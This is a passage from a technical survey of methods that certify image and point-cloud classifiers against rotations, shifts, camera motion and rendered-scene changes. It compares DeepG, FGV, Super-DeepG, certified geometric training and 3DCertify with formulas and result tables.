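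Batten and colleagues' argument is the stronger one when a single run takes minutes, as it can with exact verifiers or very large networks. It also gets stronger with each added parameter. Cutting five ranges into six pieces each turns one run into 7,776, which would take about six hours per image at 2.8 seconds per run. Neither group has tested five parameters, and the published results for PWL and Super-DeepG involve at most two.

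Even an exact verifier can benefit from some splitting, because a narrower piece leaves fewer neurons undecided. Without splitting, VENUS averaged 1,044 seconds on a convolutional MNIST network for rotations of up to 10° and certified 48% of the images. With ten pieces, it covered three times that range in 28.3 seconds on a different network. This comparison is only suggestive, because the second network had been trained on rotated images.

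A compromise would be to start with wide pieces and split only those that fail. Cohen and colleagues used equal pieces throughout, but their MNIST results allow a rough estimate of the time saved. With 10 samples and 6° pieces, Super-DeepG takes 0.13 seconds per image and certifies 86 of the 98 correctly classified images. Rerunning only the other 12 with 1° pieces would certify all 98 in an average of about 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds when every image gets 1° pieces. The saving could be greater with several parameters, where splitting every range evenly takes the most time.

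### One result with two percentages

Published certification rates can differ because papers divide by different totals. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, DeepG certified 65 of 100 images, and the network classified 74 of the 100 correctly. Balunović and colleagues divide by the 74 and report 87.8%, while the later papers by Yang and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues divide by all 100 and report 65%.

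DeepG's rate for MNIST rotations of up to 30° is also 87.8% (86 of 98 images) in the older paper, but this is a coincidence.

Yang and colleagues list DeepG's certification rate of 65%, measured on 100 images, next to an accuracy of 71.2%, which can't come from 100 images. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore be wrong, because it mixes two samples. They also give FGV's rate as 63.2%, but for 10,000 images and a different network. On the 100 images used for DeepG, FGV also certified 65%.

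Running times vary even more. Yang and colleagues measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG on the CIFAR-10 test, and Cohen and colleagues measured 2,390. Cohen and colleagues mention a slower processor and software setup, which explain part of this thirtyfold difference. Different piece widths may explain some of the rest.

The table below compares the methods on the networks trained by Balunović and colleagues, with every rate converted to a share of 100 test images. The MNIST network classified 98 of its images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 74. The "Intervals" rows show the interval method that Balunović and colleagues compared with DeepG. For FGV, the table gives the fastest run that reached its highest rate. Semantify-NN is missing because its reported results are certified angles instead of certified rates.

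| Test | Method | Bounds on each pixel | Verifier | Piece width | Certified | Time per image | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ±30° | Intervals | Two constants | DeepPoly | 6° | 7% | Similar to DeepG | Desktop PC |
| MNIST ±30° | FGV | Two constants | Interval bound propagation | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 s | V100 GPU |
| MNIST ±30° | DeepG | One line on each side | DeepPoly | 6° | 86% | 48.4 s | 20-core processor |
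| MNIST ±30° | Super-DeepG | One line on each side | CROWN or CROWN-IBP | 6° | 86% | 0.13 s | V100 GPU |
| MNIST ±30° | PWL | Up to two lines on each side | VENUS | 6° | 91% | 28.3 s, probably without the bounds | Intel i9 processor |
| MNIST ±30° | DeepG | One line on each side | DeepPoly | 1° | 98% | 211 s | 20-core processor |
| MNIST ±30° | Super-DeepG | One line on each side | CROWN or CROWN-IBP | 1° | 98% | 0.40 s | V100 GPU |
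| CIFAR-10 ±10° | Intervals | Two constants | DeepPoly | Same as DeepG's original run | 21% | Similar to DeepG | Desktop PC |
| CIFAR-10 ±10° | FGV | Two constants | Interval bound propagation | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.4 s | V100 GPU |
| CIFAR-10 ±10° | DeepG | One line on each side | DeepPoly | 1° | 65% | 2,390 s | 20-core processor |
| CIFAR-10 ±10° | Super-DeepG | One line on each side | CROWN or CROWN-IBP | 1° | 65% | 1.90 s | V100 GPU |

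## Training networks that coarse bounds can certify

The methods so far keep the network fixed and try to bound its inputs more tightly. The alternative is to train the network so that loose bounds are enough to certify it. A proof fails when looseness in the bounds eliminates the margin, but training can widen the margin and make the network less sensitive to looseness.

### Augmentation and resistance to noise

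Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in six ways and tried to certify each version against shifts of up to two pixels in both directions. With data augmentation, the network trains on randomly shifted images, here by up to four pixels. Adversarial training adds pixel noise chosen to make the network fail. DiffAI instead minimises a worst-case error, computed from bounds over a whole ball of noise. The attack and certification figures are percentages of the correctly classified images among 100:

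| Training | Accuracy | Fooled by attack | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| Adversarial and augmentation | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

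With ordinary training, the attack fools the network on 52% of the images, so no sound method could certify more than 48%. Augmentation removes most of these errors, but DeepG still leaves about half of the images undecided.

Adversarial training helps coarse bounds certify a network because the slack between each pixel's lower and upper linear bounds acts like noise added to a shifted image. If the class scores hardly react to such noise, the slack reduces the margin only slightly. Resistance to noise isn't enough by itself, since a two-pixel shift changes the image far more than the noise does.

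Interval bounds certify almost nothing unless the network was trained with both DiffAI and augmentation. The network trained this way misclassifies 2.0% of the unshifted images, compared with 0.9% for the one trained with adversarial training and augmentation. DeepG also certifies fewer images on the DiffAI network.

### Certified Geometric Training

DiffAI trained on balls of noise here, not the sets of images that shifts produce. Yang and colleagues trained on the geometric sets, in a method they call Certified Geometric Training (CGT), so they needed a verifier as fast as FGV. Semantify-NN's routine takes 33 seconds to bound the rotations of one batch of 256 MNIST images, or about two hours for one pass through the training set. FGV takes 0.003 seconds per batch.

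Suppose the parameter range consists of $K$ pieces, and let $B_k$ be the box of pixel intervals that FGV computes for piece $k$. Interval bound propagation turns this box into an interval for each class score. Let $\hat f(B_k)$ be the least favourable combination, with the lower limit for the true class $c$ and the upper limits for all the others. The ideal training loss is

$$\omega\,\ell\bigl(f(x),c\bigr)+\frac{1-\omega}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\bigl(\hat f(B_k),c\bigr),$$

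where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is small when the true class scores well above the rest. The weight $\omega$ balances accuracy on the original image against the worst case.

The worst-case term lets training reduce the loss just by narrowing the score intervals. In a two-class example, if the true class scores between 2 and 5 and the other class between 1 and 3, the worst case is 2 against 3, and the cross-entropy is 1.31. Narrowing the intervals to [3, 4] and [1.5, 2.5] leaves their midpoints unchanged, but the worst case becomes 3 against 2.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

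In a layer of weighted sums, large weights of opposite sign widen the output interval even if their effects cancel for real images. The worst-case term discourages such weights, which tightens the interval bounds but restricts what the network can compute.

The ideal loss takes far too long to evaluate. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, Yang and colleagues train with intervals 0.001° wide, so each image would need 20,000 worst-case terms at every step. They instead draw one random parameter κ for each batch and use only the small interval around it:

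$$\omega\,\ell\bigl(f(g_x(\kappa)),c\bigr)+(1-\omega)\,\ell\bigl(\hat f(B_{[\kappa-\nu,\,\kappa+\nu]}),c\bigr).$$

Averaged over many draws, the second term approximates the average over all pieces in the ideal loss. Ordinary training similarly estimates the error on the whole training set from one batch. The first term uses a transformed image instead of the original, so it also provides data augmentation.

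The random draws don't guarantee that every piece will pass. Training uses this loss for roughly 90 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, so it covers only about 90 of the 20,000 possible intervals for each image. Robustness at those angles has to generalize to the other angles and to new images. FGV checks every piece after training, so the certificate doesn't depend on the draws.

Training starts with the ordinary loss alone. The weight $\omega$ then falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 while the interval widens from zero to its final size. To choose that size, Yang and colleagues look at the widest pixel interval in each image and aim for values typical of noise training, such as 0.2 to 0.4 on MNIST. If the network performs poorly on held-out images, they reduce the size and train again.

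For a network that predicts a number $y$ instead of a class, the worst-case term is the average squared error of the two output limits. If these limits are $m-r$ and $m+r$, this average equals

$$\frac{(m-r-y)^2+(m+r-y)^2}{2}=(m-y)^2+r^2.$$

The loss therefore penalises both a wrong midpoint and a wide interval.

### Results on full test sets

Yang and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images of each dataset, using the network designs and transformations from the DeepG paper. DeepG's certified rates come from only 100 images. All rates here are shares of all test images:

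| Test | Accuracy, CGT | Certified, CGT and FGV | Accuracy, DeepG's network | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 94.2% | 99.1% | 86% |
| MNIST, shift ±2 pixels in both directions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 99.1% | 77% |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 99.1% | 92.6% | 99.3% | 34% |
| MNIST, the same four and shearing, over smaller ranges | 99.1% | 96.3% | 99.2% | 72% |
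| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 71.2% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 70.1% | 51.0% | 68.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 71.3% | 42.3% | 73.2% | 43% |

CGT's advantage is largest on MNIST with four parameters, where it certifies 92.6% of the images and DeepG certifies 34%. On CIFAR-10, the certified rates are nearly equal in two of the three tests, although the CGT network is much more accurate for rotation. In the last test, FGV certified 49% of the 100 images used for DeepG, so those images were somewhat easier than average.

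To see how much the geometric sets contribute, Yang and colleagues also trained networks in simpler ways and certified all of them with FGV. "Interval training" here means augmentation plus worst-case terms for a ball of noise around each transformed image:

| Training | MNIST shifts, accuracy | MNIST shifts, certified | CIFAR-10 rotation, accuracy | CIFAR-10 rotation, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
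| CGT | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| Interval training | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| Adversarial and augmentation | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Augmentation | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |

CGT beats interval training on both measures in both tests. On CIFAR-10, however, CGT trained on much smaller sets, with pixel intervals averaging 0.00027 wide, about 60 times narrower than the 0.016 that interval training's noise ball gives every pixel. Some of CGT's advantage may come from these smaller sets. A comparison with an equally small noise ball could test this.

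The method also works on a network that steers a car. Yang and colleagues used road scenes from a self-driving dataset released by the online education company Udacity and rotated them by up to 2° either way. They measured the average error in the steering angle, and a certified error, which is the average error of the lower or upper output limit, whichever is larger:

| Training | Average error | Certified error | Average width of certified range |
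|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

CGT reduces the certified error from 97.56° to 8.05° and the ordinary error by 0.71°. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower ordinary error to less overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to prevent overfitting, reduces the ordinary error more than CGT does but barely improves the certified error.

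The drop in certified error shows how much easier the network is to certify, but it doesn't measure how much steadier its steering has become. FGV proved practically nothing about the other two networks, because a certified range of 180° covers every angle the network can output. Their real worst-case errors may be much smaller.

### Better training or tighter bounds

Yang and colleagues conclude that training a network for certification and checking it with a fast, loose verifier is more effective than using precise bounds on a network without such training. Their evidence came from DeepG's 2019 results. The 2026 results of Cohen and colleagues allow a new comparison, with Super-DeepG's precise bounds on networks that had no training on interval bounds for geometric transformations:

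| Test | CGT and FGV: accuracy | CGT and FGV: certified | Super-DeepG: accuracy | Super-DeepG: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 94.2% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 74% | 65% |
| TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | 59% | 18% |
| TinyImageNet, scaling ±2% | 26.1% | 15.2% | 59% | 36% |
| TinyImageNet, shearing ±2% | 27.3% | 18.7% | 59% | 48% |

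Precise bounds now do at least as well in all five tests. The comparison isn't controlled, because each Super-DeepG figure comes from 100 images and the TinyImageNet networks differ. With a larger network, a WideResNet, CGT reaches 17.4% for rotation, too close to Super-DeepG's 18% to distinguish using 100 images. It reaches 21.3% for scaling and 25.7% for shearing, well below Super-DeepG's rates.

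The 2022 conclusion generally no longer holds for transformations with one parameter. It remains the best-supported one for combinations of four or five, for which Cohen and colleagues report no results. CGT networks are also much quicker to certify. On TinyImageNet rotations, FGV took 0.285 seconds per image on the smaller CGT network, while Super-DeepG took 3.73 seconds on its network, though it ran on an older GPU.

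Networks still need robust training even when the bounds are precise. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the Super-DeepG columns had both augmentation and adversarial training. When a network had neither, DeepG certified only 12% of images for two-pixel shifts. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* reports similarly low rates for a runway classifier trained without any robustness objective. Even with piecewise linear bounds, an exact verifier certified only 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for camera rotations of 1°. The paper calls for robust training in this setting.

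### The price in accuracy

Augmentation alone is the fairest baseline for measuring how much accuracy CGT loses, because the network design and the transformation are the same. Against that baseline, CGT loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST shifts and 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 rotations.

The loss of accuracy is probably much larger on TinyImageNet, but Yang and colleagues report no matching network trained without CGT. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training against pixel noise, reports 48.0% accuracy for a seven-layer network with ordinary training, while CGT's seven-layer networks reach 26% to 27%. The training set-ups differ, so the gap of about 21 points is only a rough estimate of the loss.

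The width of the training intervals controls part of this trade-off. Yang and colleagues varied it in two tests while keeping the pieces for certification the same:

| Training interval | CIFAR-10, rotation and shearing: accuracy | Certified | TinyImageNet, scaling: accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As narrow as the certified pieces | 73.5% | 45.6% | 28.5% | 9.4% |
| Slightly wider | 71.8% | 49.8% | 26.9% | 13.6% |
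| Width used in the main results | 70.1% | 51.0% | 26.1% | 15.2% |
| Wider still | 69.8% | 51.7% | 25.4% | 16.0% |
| Widest | 66.6% | 50.8% | 25.2% | 16.5% |

Accuracy falls at every step, and on CIFAR-10 the widest intervals also lower the certified rate, since an image that the network misclassifies can't be certified.

Newer training losses for pixel noise give a better trade-off between accuracy and certified rate. For noise of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues report an accuracy of 67.5% and a certified rate of 56.0% with plain interval training. MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval loss with an adversarial one, reaches 78.8% and 64.4%. CGT's worst-case term is the plain interval loss, so a similar mixture might improve its trade-off too.

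Mao and colleagues note that intervals, the loosest bounds, still train the best networks. Training with tighter bounds often gives worse results, which earlier research attributes to a loss that changes abruptly with the weights and is therefore hard to minimise.

### Work since CGT

No deterministic successor that trains on geometric sets seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but two related approaches have. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) train networks against two kinds of pixel noise at once, one with a limit on the change to each pixel and one with a limit on the total change. They then certify the networks against geometric transformations not used in training. Compared with training on one kind of noise, this raises the certified rate by up to 0.6 percentage points on MNIST and 6.8 on CIFAR-10.

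Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, study a robot arm whose camera may move up to 1 mm along each axis and turn up to 1° about each axis. Bounds become too loose if they pass through the large network that processes the images, so the researchers freeze that network, compress its output to 32 numbers, and measure how much camera movements change those numbers. They then train only the small network that turns the numbers into arm movements, penalizing the width of its output bounds.

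This training reduced the arm's largest deviation, at a confidence level of 99%, from 0.191 to 0.111 in the robot's command units (the median of three training runs). Adversarial training on the same 32 numbers reduced it to 0.138. The guarantee is statistical because it rests on sampled camera positions. Huang and colleagues note that a deterministic bound on how camera movements change the 32 numbers would bring the method closer to a full proof.

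## Camera motion, rendered scenes, point clouds and free deformations

The transformations so far act on a flat image. But cameras turn and move in three dimensions, objects in a scene move separately, and some sensors record points in space instead of pixels. The two-step method also works in these cases if each network input is a known function of some parameters and the certifier can bound that function.

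### A camera moving over a flat surface

When a camera moves, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, so computing the new picture from the old one normally requires knowing the distance to everything in view. A flat surface such as a road sign or a runway is an exception, because a homography relates any two photographs of it. A homography maps straight lines to straight lines but, unlike a rotation or a shear, can make parallel lines converge. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* uses homographies to extend the piecewise linear method to camera motion.

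Let $R$ and $t$ be the rotation and shift between the two camera positions, $n$ the direction perpendicular to the surface, and $d$ the surface's offset from the first camera. The homography is the matrix

$$H=K\left(R-\frac1d\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}f&0&x_c\\0&f&y_c\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(x_c,y_c)$ is the centre of the image. The formula assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view of the surface.

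The certifier finds the source point of an output pixel $(u,v)$ by multiplying $(u,v,1)$ by $H^{-1}$. If the result is $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$, the source point is $(h_1/h_3,\;h_2/h_3)$. The earlier transformations don't need this division because their $h_3$ is always 1.

The parameter κ is the change in the camera's pose, which consists of three angles and three shifts. The experiments vary one of these six at a time. Three of the motions reproduce familiar transformations. Rolling the camera about its viewing direction rotates the picture. For a level camera above the ground, moving sideways shears the picture and moving up or down stretches it vertically. The other three motions, pitch (tilting up or down), yaw (turning left or right) and forward motion, are new.

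(The supplement's formula for the sideways source point has a slip. It contains $y_c/f$ where the matrix above it gives $y_c/z$, with $z$ the camera's vertical position relative to the ground. The slope printed below it repeats the slip, so anyone reusing these formulas should start from the matrix.)

#### The path of a pixel under yaw

For a yaw turn by an angle ψ, the source point is

$$u_0=x_c+f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+(u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi},\qquad v_0=y_c+f\,\frac{v-y_c}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi}.$$

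Neither $n$ nor $d$ appears, because the camera turns without moving. This case therefore doesn't require a flat scene.

The formulas become simpler with the horizontal angle $a$ between the viewing direction and the ray through the pixel, for which $\tan a=(u-x_c)/f$:

$$u_0=x_c+f\tan(a+\psi),\qquad v_0=y_c+(v-y_c)\,\frac{\cos a}{\cos(a+\psi)}.$$

The turn adds ψ to the angle of the ray. If the focal length is 40 pixels, for example, a pixel 13 columns to the right of the centre and 10 rows below it has a ray at an angle of 18°. After a turn of 5°, its source point lies 16.98 columns to the right and 10.33 rows below, so it has moved by about 4 columns and a third of a row. The source point of the central pixel moves by only 3.5 columns.

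#### Where the denominator vanishes

The denominator in both formulas is zero when $a+\psi$ reaches 90°. The ray is then parallel to the original image plane and never meets it, so the pixel has no source point. As $a+\psi$ approaches 90°, the source point moves towards infinity, so no Lipschitz constant can hold.

The critical turn for a pixel is $\arctan\bigl(f/(u-x_c)\bigr)$, or 90° in the central column. In the experiments it was between 72° and 90°, and the widest range tested was 20°, so the problem never arose. For forward motion, the critical distance is $fz/(v-y_c)$, which is shorter when the camera is closer to the ground.

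Away from the critical angle, the slopes of the source coordinates are

$$\frac{\partial u_0}{\partial\psi}=\frac{f}{\cos^2(a+\psi)},\qquad \frac{\partial v_0}{\partial\psi}=(v-y_c)\cos a\,\frac{\sin(a+\psi)}{\cos^2(a+\psi)}.$$

Both are steepest at one end of the range, so the certifier only has to evaluate the two ends. Durand and colleagues also check the angle $\psi=-a$ for the horizontal slope, because its derivative is zero there. The slope is smallest at that angle, but the extra check does no harm.

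For the example pixel and turns from 0 to 5°, the steepest slopes are 47.2 columns and 4.4 rows per radian. Neighbouring pixels differ in brightness by at most 1, so the pixel curve changes by at most 51.6 per radian, or 0.90 per degree, compared with a limit of about 24 per radian for a flat rotation of the same pixel. Adding the slope of the fitted line to the 51.6 limit gives the Lipschitz constant, and the rest of the piecewise linear algorithm stays the same. The verifier is again VENUS, which Durand and colleagues changed to compute each neuron's limits from the lines instead of from fixed intervals.

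#### Certified rates for camera motion

The main tests used 100 images per dataset and networks from the verification competition:

| Motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
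| Average time to bound the images | 42 s | 1,859 s | 293 s |
| Average time to check the network | 8 s | 41 s | 5,324 s |

Durand and colleagues say the rates are higher for roll and sideways motion because rotation and shearing are common in data augmentation and closer to pixel noise. How far the pixels move probably matters too. MNIST digits have no real camera, so the researchers had to choose a focal length. A smallest critical angle of 72° means the picture spans about 36°. A yaw of 5° then shifts a digit by more than three pixels, whereas a roll of 5° leaves the centre in place and moves even the corners by less than two.

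Deeper networks did worse. The MNIST rate for yaw fell from 25% with two layers to 15% with four and 7% with six. It also depends strongly on the range:

| Largest yaw | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, MNIST | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this fall is due to looser bounds on wider ranges, and parameter splitting could tighten those bounds. But splitting the 5° range into 1° pieces could not raise its rate above 76%, because the first piece would be the 1° range already in the table, whose rate is 76%.

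For traffic signs, VENUS timed out on 178 of the 600 cases. In the others, either the network misclassified the original image or VENUS found a misclassified image in the relaxed set, and that image may not correspond to any camera pose. The 0% therefore doesn't mean that a camera movement fools the network on every sign.

The most practical test used the runway classifier mentioned earlier, which detects whether a runway is visible. Durand and colleagues trained this small residual network on 32×32 images of landing approaches, with random rotations, shifts and changes of perspective. It classified 594 of 656 test images correctly, but the certified rates were only 16% for shifts of up to 10 cm and 1% for turns of up to 1°.

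The figure for 10 cm is surprisingly low. From a height of 100 m, moving 10 cm sideways shifts the bottom row of a 32×32 image by only 0.016 pixels, so hardly any pixel changes noticeably. If this test used the same tolerance of 0.01 as the others, the correction alone could add about as much uncertainty to each pixel as the motion does. A network without robust training may fail because of that added uncertainty. Repeating the test with a smaller tolerance would help separate the two effects.

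### Every image a scene can produce

Most scenes have depth. As a camera moves around a parked aircraft, some surfaces come into view and others disappear, so the old image doesn't contain enough information to compute the new one. The alternative is to start from a three-dimensional model and bound the images that a renderer can produce from it.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) did this for Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A later paper with the same main title (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) added neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a neural network gives the colour and opacity at each point in space. It also uses the bounded images to certify other networks.

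The parameter is the camera's position and orientation, and it can also include uncertainty about the scene itself. For splats, the program projects every blob onto the image and computes its opacity $a_i$ at the pixel. It then blends the colours $c_i$, with nearer blobs hiding those behind them:

$$\text{colour}=\sum_i c_i\,a_i\prod_{j\ \text{in front of}\ i}(1-a_j).$$

Both papers bound this program one operation at a time, using the linear bounds of CROWN. This approach gave loose bounds for flat transformations, so the papers rewrite three operations to tighten the bounds.

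Sorting the blobs by depth is the hardest step. If a change of pose can swap two blobs, separate bounds on each place in the order allow one blob to occupy both places, so the pixel's bound may include its colour twice. The researchers instead compare the depths of every pair and multiply by $1-a_j$ only if blob $j$ is nearer than blob $i$. In an example with three blobs, this lowers the upper bound on a pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, close to the maximum of 0.574 found by sampling. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of blobs, so a model of a toy bulldozer with 56,989 blobs requires over three billion, which the program processes in batches on a GPU.

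The opacity of a blob depends on the inverse of a matrix $X$ that describes the blob's outline in the image. The usual formula divides by the determinant, which gives very loose bounds if the determinant can be close to zero. The papers replace it with a series around a fixed matrix $X_0$:

$$X^{-1}=X_0^{-1}\left(I+\Delta+\Delta^2+\dots\right),\qquad \Delta=-(X-X_0)X_0^{-1}.$$

They keep the first few terms and add a bound on the rest. In their example, the width of the bounds falls from 1.22 to 0.70, compared with 0.66 from sampling.

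The third change avoids repeating opacities across the products in the blending formula. If the order of the points is fixed, the program can start with the farthest one and repeatedly replace the colour so far by $a_ic_i+(1-a_i)\cdot\text{colour}$, so each opacity enters at only one step. For five points, this narrows the range from [0.780, 1.029] to [0.826, 0.926], compared with [0.831, 0.922] from sampling. Points along a ray in a NeRF always keep their order, but splats do so only if the camera moves without turning, because a shift changes all their depths by the same amount.

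The bounds on whole images are still loose. For the bulldozer and a yaw range of 0.1 radians, the average distance between a pixel's upper and lower colour was 0.51 with splats and 0.40 with a NeRF, compared with 0.22 from sampling. The largest distance was 1.73, the distance from black to white, so the bounds exclude no colour for at least one pixel. These figures are hard to reconcile with the over-approximation error of at most 3% that the later paper's abstract reports. Computing the bounds for this 80×80 image took 22 minutes with splats and 25 with a NeRF.

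Li and colleagues also compared their program with an older method that handles camera shifts, but not turns, in scenes made of triangles. Their program was up to 14 times as fast, but its average gap grew faster as the range widened. For one view of a road with pine trees, the average gap was 0.24 with their program and 0.05 with the older method.

To certify a classifier, Ji and colleagues moved the camera in a full circle around an object, cut the circle into pieces, and passed the bounded images for each piece through a CIFAR-10 network with CROWN:

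| Object and model | Pieces | Correct in all samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 h |
| Car, splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 h |
| Truck, splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 h |
| Airplane, NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 h |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 h |

The percentages are shares of the pieces for a single object, not of test images. A piece is about 0.006° wide for splats and 0.11° for NeRFs. The certificate therefore shows the viewing angles from which the classifier is reliable. Side views of the airplane and the car were easier to certify than views that show less of the object.

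Ji and colleagues applied the same bounds to networks that perform other tasks. They certified between 22% and 70% of the pieces for a network that estimates relative position, with an allowed error of 20%. They certified between 42% and 80% for an object detector.

### Several objects moving at once

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) study neural networks that control a simulated machine from images of it. One arm in the image may turn while another turns the opposite way, so no single transformation describes the change. They therefore give each object its own transformation, with the machine's state as the parameter.

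One of the machines, Acrobot, is a double pendulum with joint angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The picture of the first arm rotates by $\theta_1$. The picture of the second arm rotates by $\theta_2$ and then shifts by $(r\cos\theta_1,\,r\sin\theta_1)$ to stay attached to the first, where $r$ is the length of the first arm in pixels.

Each object has a picture $Y_i$ and a mask $\alpha_i$, which is 1 where the object covers the background and 0 elsewhere. DeepG computes linear bounds on both as the object moves. The program then pastes the objects onto the background $Y_0$ one after another. For a single object, the result is

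$$Y=(1-\alpha_1)\,Y_0+\alpha_1Y_1.$$

This is the same blending step as in a NeRF, except that the user fixes the order in advance. The product of mask and picture is not linear, so a modified version of CROWN relaxes it, starting from DeepG's linear bounds. According to Estornell and colleagues, using CROWN for the geometric transformations as well can take too much memory and give useless bounds.

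CROWN also bounds the controller's action. Combining that range of actions with the equations of motion gives a box that contains every possible next state, and this box becomes the parameter range for the next step. Looseness can therefore grow from step to step, because a larger box of states leads to wider bounds on the image, which allow more actions and so an even larger box.

The results are boxes of future states instead of certified rates. For a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot, the boxes stayed informative for several steps, although they widened noticeably for Acrobot's second arm. Bounding a 100×100 colour image took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for the cart and 26.2 for Acrobot. Controllers for larger images tended to have looser boxes, but each image size had its own controller, so the cause could be either the images or the controllers' behaviour.

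The method works only if the user can separate the scene into objects and knows how each object looks in a given state. This is easy in a simulator and much harder with a real camera.

### Rotating a cloud of points

Laser scanners produce point clouds, which are unordered lists of points in space. Rotating a cloud moves each point along a circle and requires no interpolation, so the coordinates are smooth functions of the angle. This makes the first step of certification much easier than for images.

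Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, introduced a verifier called 3DCertify that takes advantage of this. The parameter θ is an angle or the strength of a shear, twist or taper. For each coordinate $g(\theta)$, 3DCertify takes the tangent at the middle $m$ of the range and bounds the error of this approximation:

$$g(\theta)=g(m)+g'(m)(\theta-m)+\tfrac12\,g''(\xi)(\theta-m)^2,$$

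where ξ is an unknown angle between $m$ and θ. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit on the last term. Adding each limit to the tangent gives two parallel lines that enclose the coordinate. This takes a fixed amount of work, with no samples, linear programs or searches.

The paper's example rotates the point (1, 1, 1) about the vertical axis by up to 90° either way. Its first coordinate is $\cos\theta-\sin\theta$, the tangent is $1-\theta$, and the error lies between $-\pi^2/4$ and $\pi^2/8$. This puts the two bounding lines 3.70 apart. The coordinate only varies between −1 and 1.41, so a plain interval is tighter for such a wide range. But on a piece 2° wide, the width in most of the paper's rotation tests, the lines are only 0.00016 apart, while the coordinate varies by 0.035.

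Lorenz and colleagues also adapted DeepG to point clouds and compared both methods with intervals and with Semantify-NN's implicit splitting. The network was PointNet, which processes each point separately and then combines the results. The rates are shares of the correctly classified objects among 100:

| Rotation | Intervals | Implicit splitting | DeepG for point clouds | Tangent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
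| One axis, ±60° | 54.3% | 80.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Two axes, ±10° | 3.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Three axes, ±2° | 1.1% | 1.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| Three axes, ±5° | 0.0% | 1.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The tangent method is almost as precise as DeepG and much faster. For a combination of twisting, tapering and rotation, it computed the bounds in 65 milliseconds, while DeepG took 65 seconds. Both certified 5.4% of the objects. The largest loss of precision came with strong twisting and a rotation of 1°, where the tangent method certified 7.6% and DeepG 16.3%.

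The second step becomes the main difficulty. PointNet takes the maximum of each feature over all points, and DeepPoly's upper limit for a maximum is a constant. Suppose $x_1$ lies in [−1, 0.25] and $x_2$ in [0, 1]. DeepPoly uses $\max(x_1,x_2)\le1$, but the tighter limit $0.25+0.75x_2$ is also valid and still depends on $x_2$. 3DCertify finds such limits by computing a convex hull. This is too slow when there are many inputs, so it takes the maximum over groups of at most ten and then over the results. For rotations of up to 3° without splitting, the tighter limits raised the certified rate from 91.3% to 93.5% with 64 points, and from 51.1% to 66.7% with 256.

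Lorenz and colleagues left out PointNet's alignment networks, which improve its accuracy, because verifiers of this kind could not bound them efficiently. They also certified a network that labels the parts of an object, such as the legs of a chair. For rotations of up to 10°, 95.6% of the correctly labelled points provably kept their labels.

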